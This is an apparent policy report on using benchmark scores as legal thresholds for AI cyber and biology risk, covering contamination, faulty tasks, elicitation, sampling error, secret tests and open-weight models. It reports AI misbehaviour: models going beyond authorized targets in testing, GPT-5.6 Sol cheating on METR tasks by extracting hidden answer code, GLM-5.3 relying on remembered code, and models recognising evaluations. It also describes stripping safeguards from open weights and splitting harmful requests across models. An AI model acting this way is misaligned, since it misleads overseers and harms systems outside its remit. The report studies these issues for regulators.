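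OpenAI's own test ranked the models the other way round, with Sol going beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. But every ability test in the table puts Astra at least level with Sol, while the behaviour tests give conflicting results about which model is worse, so a score for unrequested behaviour is even harder to use as a threshold than a score for ability.

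The two problems also need different rules. To keep criminals from using a capable model, a regulator can restrict who gets it when the developer releases it. This would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing. A rule that takes effect only after a benchmark score is known can't prevent an accident during the benchmark run, so developers need secure test environments and close monitoring before they know the score.

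### Why the same rule fits biology and cyber badly

In biology, models' scores on written tests suggested more help than researchers could measure in the laboratory trial. In cyber, models reached the top scores on the short exercises, so it took harder tests to show the large differences among them.

A law could impose the same duties on any model that reaches expert level on a standard biology or cyber test. In biology, it would cover many models whose practical value to an attacker is uncertain. In cyber, a test of short tasks would put Sol and Astra in the same category, although only Astra could take over Zero Energy. The same duties might therefore be too strict for Sol or too weak for Astra.

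Replacing the short tasks with Zero Energy would cause the opposite problem. Sol would fail the test, so the duties would not apply to it, even though it solved 34 challenges on real systems. A low score on a very hard cyber test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Regulators could instead use several tests of increasing difficulty and attach stricter duties to each harder test. This would work better than one cut-off, but someone would have to build and maintain all the tests.

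They would also have to keep changing the cut-offs. Irregular warns that a result from June can't be compared with one from September, even on the same version of FrontierCyber, because someone may have since published a flaw that the later model can look up or remember. A cut-off that stays in force for years would gradually measure something different. The classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 may avoid some of this, since their designers can keep the tasks secret, but secrecy doesn't stop models from improving. AISI misjudged how long Zero Energy would last, even though it was new.

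A rule based on benchmarks still makes the most sense for cyber. A model that takes over a realistic network has done much of what an attacker would want it to do, and no beginner has to carry out its instructions in a laboratory. This makes the order's focus on cyber easier to defend.

A cyber test can't provide information about the victims. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, and its range represents only one of the millions of networks attackers could choose. The same model might fail against a company with a good security team but cause serious harm to a hospital with old, unpatched machines. To estimate damage from a success rate, a regulator would need a risk model that includes who is likely to attack, which targets they would choose and how well those targets can defend themselves.

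## How far can the score itself be trusted?

A benchmark can test the right skill and still give a misleading score. Leaked answers can raise a score by more than ten percentage points, faulty tasks can raise or lower it, and a small testing budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. These errors matter most for models near a legal threshold.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted test questions in the training data. The models memorized the questions and scored higher as a result. In one experiment, the effect was stronger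 in larger models and when the questions appeared more often.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a typing error. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5 points.

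This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the researchers counted a leak only if the model reproduced the whole question and answer, so they may have missed some leaks.

Developers can also train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark without using the test questions. To see how much familiarity helps, the same researchers tested two models on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions of those tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. If regulation applied to models scoring at least 70%, both would be covered based on the original tasks but neither based on the modified ones. The modified tasks may be somewhat harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

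Contamination often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 older public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them, and no model moved more than three places. The older models had probably memorized the tests to a similar degree, whereas ERNIE had memorized far more than its rivals.

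A stable ranking helps a customer choose between models, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a legal threshold is an absolute number. If every model gains eight points from leaked questions, the order stays the same but more models cross the threshold. The gain can be large. Xiao and Cheng also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. These models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases, after a correction for differences in difficulty.

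Contamination mostly causes false alarms, since it makes a model look more capable than it is. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions are less likely than easy ones to leak into training data, because specialists write them and fewer people see them. A regulator may therefore learn more from a model's results on the hardest questions than from its total score.

### Faulty tasks

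The best-documented benchmark errors are in programming benchmarks, which are outside the threat domains but have had unusually thorough audits. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after three experts had independently checked each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one case, the automatic tests required a function whose name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every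 other problem and none of these would score about 84%.

Contamination raised the scores, which partly hid how much the faulty tests had lowered them. The total score doesn't show how large either effect was. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled details from the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some tasks.

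OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with final human checks, flagged 200 tasks (27.4%), while a group of software engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, as before, but others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers thought insufficient checking was the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

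The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's two figures, which would be about 23% and 25% without the tasks whose tests were too lenient.

The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and memory or lucky guesses would explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

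These error rates don't carry over directly to tests of biology or hacking. But OpenAI uses coding results in its safety decisions, and under Magic's policy a coding score determined when the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities. Programming tasks are also relatively easy to audit because an engineer can run the code, whereas few people are qualified to check a virology answer key, and checking it properly might take laboratory work.

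### Testing that stops too early

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only the test setup unless it says how the testers elicited the result. Reporting the elicitation method matters most when a model fails.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that a failure to find a dangerous ability is stronger evidence of its absence when the same method would usually find the ability in a model that has it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test never reports an ability that isn't there. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9% if the method detects a real ability 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if it detects one 20% of the time.

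Testers need a positive control to estimate that detection rate, meaning a model they already know has the ability. For cyber, they can use a model that has broken into similar systems. Biological weapons have no obvious equivalent, because nobody has confirmed which models, if any, could guide someone through the whole process.

The amount of text a model can process during a test can matter as much as the test's method. Testers usually limit this amount, which they count in tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised its limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's first simulated company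 network, with less than 30 million tokens, so a regulator with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

Attackers could easily afford to give a model 50 million tokens per run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of such a run at about $10. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

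More computing power doesn't improve every score. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as it can by running code. A small budget is therefore a bigger problem for cyber tests than for written biology exams. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting how performance changes with the budget instead of a single score. A regulator could still base a threshold on those results, but would have to specify a budget and raise it as computing gets cheaper.

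### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in 10 independent tries and 92% in 50. A test that gives the model one try at each task could therefore make it look nearly harmless when an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed.

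The formula overstates the danger if the tries fail for the same reason. Suppose a model scores 5% on 100 tasks because it can always do five of them and never the other 95. After 50 tries at every task, it would still have solved only five. Testers can check for this by repeating each task, but that multiplies the cost of testing.

Attempts can also affect each other. An alerted target is harder to attack a second time, while a model that learns from its mistakes may do better than the formula predicts. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded, and this is easier in hacking than in biology.

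### Refusals and models that recognize a test

A model's refusals make its score ambiguous. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other 30. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, it scores 50%. If they leave refusals out, it scores 71%. If the model knew every answer it withheld, it could have scored 80%. If a law applied to models that score above 60%, whether it covered this model would depend on how testers counted refusals.

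Testers can avoid most of this problem if the developer gives them a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably has fewer restrictions. A regulator without this access would have to report the range of possible scores.

Models can also often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

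A model that behaves differently during a test could get a score that is too low or too high. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models think about being tested during an ordinary test, or whether they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that recognizing a test and acting on it are separate abilities, and another that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested.

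At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. That evaluation tested behaviour, and it is less clear how much recognition changes scores on tests of ability. Until someone measures this effect, regulators can't correct a score for it, but they can give a low score less weight when the model shows signs of having recognized the test.

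### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

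METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies an invented legal threshold of 48 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would the law cover Sol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, but the interval includes values below the threshold |
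| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Depending on the scoring rule, the same test results could put a model on either side of the threshold. METR's usual rule counts the extraction of hidden code as a failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work. But a regulator worried about hacking might see the extraction as evidence of a dangerous skill. Counting it as a success could overstate the model's ability, because a shortcut through a very long task doesn't show that a model can sustain a very long project.

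METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Expert evaluators can use judgement like this when a measurement fails, but a law with a fixed threshold needs a number. METR also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so legislators would have to specify much more than the name of the test.

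### Scores close to the threshold

Even a test without these faults has sampling error, because its questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a score near 60% on 200 questions, that is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction.

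A model that would answer 62% of all relevant questions correctly would still score below a 60% threshold on about a quarter of 200-question tests. Reducing the margin of error to two percentage points would take about 2,300 questions, several times as many as DualChem or the Virology Capabilities Test has.

A regulator therefore has to decide whether to cover a model whose confidence interval includes 60%. It could exempt a model only if the whole interval is below 60%, which would require a score of about 53% or less. This rule would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones.

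The threshold also changes what developers want from a test. If a model that scores 59% avoids expensive duties and one that scores 61% doesn't, a developer near the line has little reason to try hard to draw out its model's abilities. It can benefit without being dishonest, by stopping tests once it has the result it prefers. Under Executive Order 14409, some developers may instead want their models to be covered, because covered status can also mark a model as a useful tool for defenders.

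Nobody appears to have measured how a legal threshold affects scores. The closest evidence is that models score lower on modified coding tasks, which suggests that developers' knowing the test affects scores, but those developers wanted high scores.

Regulators can limit the problem by fixing the budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals in advance, and by counting every run. If a developer could test a model in three versions on the 200 questions and submit only the lowest score, a model with a true rate of 62% would have a nearly 60% chance of scoring below the threshold, up from about a quarter. Independent testers would also help, although they depend on the developer for access. METR, for example, worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

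### Would secret tests solve the problem?

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own. Scale builds such tests, so it has an interest in saying this, but the evidence on contamination supports him. OpenAI also concluded from its first audit that the field needs more privately written benchmarks.

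Classifying a test goes further, because the law then restricts who can see it. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the US scheme but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A Semafor columnist notes that governments don't use secret tests for car safety or new medicines, but adds that they would want to keep knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private anyway. The case for secrecy is probably strongest for cyber and nuclear weapons, where the test questions themselves could help an attacker.

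However, keeping the questions secret doesn't solve the problems of small budgets, refusals or sampling error, and it makes faulty tasks harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. If 30% of the tasks in a classified benchmark were broken, only the few people with access could notice. A developer may also be able to see secret questions when testers send them to a model on its servers, so the government would need secure arrangements or a steady supply of new questions.

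Hickok's main objection is that outsiders can't tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and she says people can't use freedom of information requests to obtain the criteria or the results. Even some of a model's own developers might not learn its score if they lack security clearance. She also worries that the administration could use the process to favour some companies over others. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. Smaller rivals may reasonably feel at a disadvantage, although the review doesn't show that the three companies received favourable treatment.

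The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is less clear about the second power, but the concern is reasonable under either reading. If an agency writes a flawed test and also interprets the results, no one else can catch the mistake.

The organization proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. A second group of experts could then find faulty tasks without publishing them. But this would take extra time, and because the government funds the centres, they might be more willing to correct a technical error than to challenge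 a decision the agencies cared about.

The government could also publish more about the test without revealing the questions, including the number of tasks, the budget each model gets, the rules for scoring refusals and cheating, and the number of faults reviewers have found. This would probably tell an attacker very little. Whether to publish the threshold is a harder choice. Developers who know it can aim just below it, but if it is secret, they can't predict whether the rules will cover their models, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

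## Does a classification still hold after a model is modified, copied or given new tools?

A classification can stop being accurate after a model is modified, copied or given new tools, because a benchmark score describes one version of a model in one setting. Most changes add no dangerous ability, but further training alone can make a model much better at hacking, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can weaken its safeguards. Open-weight models also catch up with the leading closed models in about four to seven months, so a rule that covers only the leading models mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities.

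CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a score depends on the setup tested. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI, ran a compressed version on its own servers and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that compression had not reduced performance much. The model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external safeguards off to measure ability and with them on to measure refusals.

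The table shows four ways an ability can spread beyond the version that testers ran.

| Route | What happens | Effect on the score | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Someone continues to train a finished model | Can rise or fall | Can add abilities or remove refusals |
| Release of weights | The developer publishes the parameters | None | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
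| Distillation | A model, usually a smaller one, learns from another model's outputs | The new model needs its own score | The ability spreads to a cheaper model, perhaps without the safeguards |
| New tools | The model gets a search engine, software or another model to work with | Rises where the tools help | The model may be able to act as well as advise |

### Further training

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company says it kept the same base model, which comes from the first and usually most expensive stage of training, and that every gain came from later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the new model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

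A regulator who assumed that GLM-5.3 was only as capable as GLM-5.2 would have seriously underestimated it. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks on an internal Anthropic test, while GLM-5.2 never did. On ExploitBench, a public test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, managed 56.

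Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent tests are useful here. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may therefore be familiarity with the software.

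Further training doesn't always produce a dangerous model, even when that is the aim. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its High level in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. This was reassuring about that model, but developers can now get much more from later training, as GLM-5.3 shows.

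Developers can also make dangerous knowledge harder to add later by removing hazardous text from the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. These were small models, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a frontier model that can infer some of the missing knowledge.

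### Release of the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its score stays the same but its safeguards become much less reliable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model.

GLM-5.2 had few effective safeguards to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it on cyber tasks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

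CAISI got a more mixed result. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of 10 tasks that involved developing a working attack. SaferAI's tasks may also have looked like ordinary security work. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than US models but less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so it says the model could be easier to misuse than its results show. Kumari reports that Anthropic made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less but still did most normal tasks. A regulator can keep using an ability score measured before release, but should not count on the safeguards when deciding which duties apply.

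### Distillation

Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability at low cost. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its 671-billion-parameter model. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's examples, it scored only 47%. These results cover mathematics rather than weapons-related skills, but there is no obvious reason distillation would work only for harmless skills.

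A White House memorandum from April, quoted in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), says that models made by unauthorized distillation match the originals on "select benchmarks" but lack their full performance. If so, benchmarks would exaggerate the danger of such models. Lebovic replies that the memorandum's claim is no longer consistently true, and cites the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

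CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 offer the memorandum some support. Z.ai claimed, based on standard coding tests, that the model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. However, nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 is a distilled model. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it might have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents this as unproven. A regulator usually can't tell from the outside how a developer obtained its training data, so it has to test the new model directly.

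### New tools

Tools can give a model information it lacks. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* contained little knowledge of biological threats, but they could use such information when the researchers included it in the prompt. A search engine could also supply that information. A low score on a closed-book biology test, though accurate for the model alone, would therefore be misleading for a product that connects the model to a library of scientific papers.

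The software around a model affects coding and hacking results too. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on a test of difficult software projects while running inside Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. The ranking applies to that combination, and GLM-5.3 might do better or worse with other software.

Smaller models can also do more when someone gives them the right information. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's time. A test that required the model to find the flaws itself could have missed this ability, even though attackers can read the same public information.

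### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier through these routes and their developers' own research. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It used an index that combines many benchmarks, whereas AISI and CAISI compared individual models.

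| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | The best since January 2026 | The best at an earlier date | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI's general tests | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

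It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Both findings can be right, since Chinese developers may have put more effort into coding and hacking than into other skills. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

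In July AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump in ability. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 roughly matched it on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 still trails on broader tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 Irregular scenarios, although GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 did not take identical tests.

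Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5, an advantage the benchmark score would not reflect.

### What the lag does to a rule for the leading models

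Suppose a rule covers only state-of-the-art models. In January the best closed model scores 60% on a cyber test, so the rule covers it. By May the best closed model scores 70%, and an open-weight model scores 60%. The rule now covers only the model that scores 70%, even though anyone can now download a model with the ability that justified special duties in January, probably with weaker safeguards.

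The US framework seems to have this problem, since it reportedly covers only closed, state-of-the-art models. It would exclude GLM-5.3 for being open, and probably also for being Chinese. A fixed threshold would at least keep covering the same level of ability, but it would apply to more models every year. It also would not give the US government power over a developer in Beijing or over copies people have already downloaded.

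A rule that covers only the leaders can still be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview during its restricted release. But flaws still have to be fixed once they are found, and a lag of four to seven months gives a hospital or local utility little time to update old equipment. The lag may help defenders less in biology, because society can't remove people's biological vulnerabilities the way a company patches software.

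### Specialised biological models

Some models that matter for biological risk would never rank among the leaders on general tests. Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and predict the properties of sequences or design new ones. Many can't process written questions, so they couldn't get a meaningful score on the Virology Capabilities Test.

They can still produce designs that work in a laboratory. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using specialised models called Evo to design whole genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. This was legitimate research. No chatbot benchmark measures this kind of ability.

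RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, published the most detailed review of such tools the same month. They examined 57 leading tools and placed 13 in their highest category of concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that 61.5% of these high-concern tools were fully open source, and cites a separate survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

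One safeguard is to leave sensitive data out of training, as Evo's developers did with viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge. This result is less encouraging than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and suggests that filtering may work differently for models trained on biological sequences.

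These tools are mainly useful to people who already know biology, and someone still has to make and test the designs, which limits how many people could misuse them. But help at one difficult step could matter most to skilled teams, and a chatbot that can operate a specialised tool might let more people use it.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that US policy pays too much attention to large language models and too little to small systems built for one purpose. Most of their examples are military, such as the small models that Ukrainian forces run on modest hardware, but the argument also applies to biology. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10^23 operations instead of 10^26), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. European Commission guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose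 only if it can generate language, images or video, so a model that works only with DNA would normally fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

### When does a modified model count as a new one?

The same guidelines, from July 2025, give the most precise legal answer. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk category, the modifier takes on the stricter duties for that category. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original's compute can use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

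This rule is clear, and it spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the threshold. But the rule is based on how much compute a modification uses, rather than how it changes the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and another company trains it on 300 million more, the largest amount in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. If each token takes about the same compute, the modification uses 0.002% of the original compute. The company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. Someone who only removes the model's refusals may need even less compute, although that change could make the model much more dangerous to release.

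If a developer trains a separate model on another model's outputs, the test is instead whether training the new model took more than 10^25 operations. Several strong open-weight models fall below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and gives it 148 points on its index. GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps ten times as much compute, though that estimate is speculative. The Commission could still designate a model like Kimi K2.5, but only case by case.

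California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model. That wording could cover an important change even if it was cheap to make. Developers decide what counts as "substantially" modified, unless a regulator or court disagrees.

### Which changes should trigger a new test?

The best argument against frequent retesting is that most modifications add no dangerous ability. Companies usually adapt models to answer customers in a certain style, work in another language or run on cheaper hardware. CAISI checked its compressed copy of GLM-5.2 and found that the compression made little difference. If every such change required a full evaluation with experts, regulators would spend most of their time on harmless products.

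A reasonable alternative is the EU's Code of Practice, under which signatories agree to update their risk assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training or access to new tools, and at least every six months for their most capable models. Because the test is whether capabilities have changed, even a cheap modification can require an update. But the code applies only to companies that have signed it and have systemic-risk models.

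Regulators could make the list more specific. A developer should probably retest a model after training it on hacking, virology or other material close to a threat, even if the training used little compute. The developer should probably also retest after connecting the model to a tool that can act in the world or supply specialist knowledge, such as a biological design model, or after greatly increasing the amount of text the model can process in a run. A change to the model's tone or language would need only a quick check.

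Benchmarks work well for that quick check. If a developer runs the same test with the same settings before and after a change, many of the errors that distort a single score affect both results about equally. A jump of 15 points would be a good reason for a full evaluation, even if nobody knew exactly how dangerous the model was at either score. The comparison would be less reliable if the new training included the test questions or if new tools gave the model access to the answers.

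Measures that depend on reporting don't work when someone modifies a downloaded model in private, since that person has no reason to report the change. The important test for open-weight models therefore has to happen before release, and it should include versions that testers have trained to be as dangerous as they can make them, as OpenAI did in 2025. The developer also needs a fixed standard for deciding what to do with the result. OpenAI was partly reassured that its model barely exceeded other open-weight models. If every developer reasons that way, each release can look like a small step while the ability available to everyone keeps growing.

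## What do capability scores miss about deliberate misuse?

A capability score doesn't show how hard it is to get dangerous help out of a model, or what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly and using several models. Two products that run on the same model can therefore have the same score but present very different risks. In real cyber operations, attackers have used models that a high capability threshold would probably have missed.

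### How an attacker differs from a test-taker

Benchmarks usually report an average, but an attacker can choose the target, the model and the wording, and needs only one approach that works. A safeguard that blocks 99 out of 100 kinds of harmful request scores very well on average, but it still fails against an attacker who finds the hundredth.

Attackers can also divide a project into separate requests. Someone planning a network intrusion might ask for several pieces of ordinary code, none of which reveals the purpose. A safeguard that checks each request separately has little evidence of misuse to detect, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to programmers.

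Someone can split a harmful task between models. A well-protected model might do the hard parts that look innocent, while a weaker model with few safeguards does the rest.

### What a model can do and what it gives away

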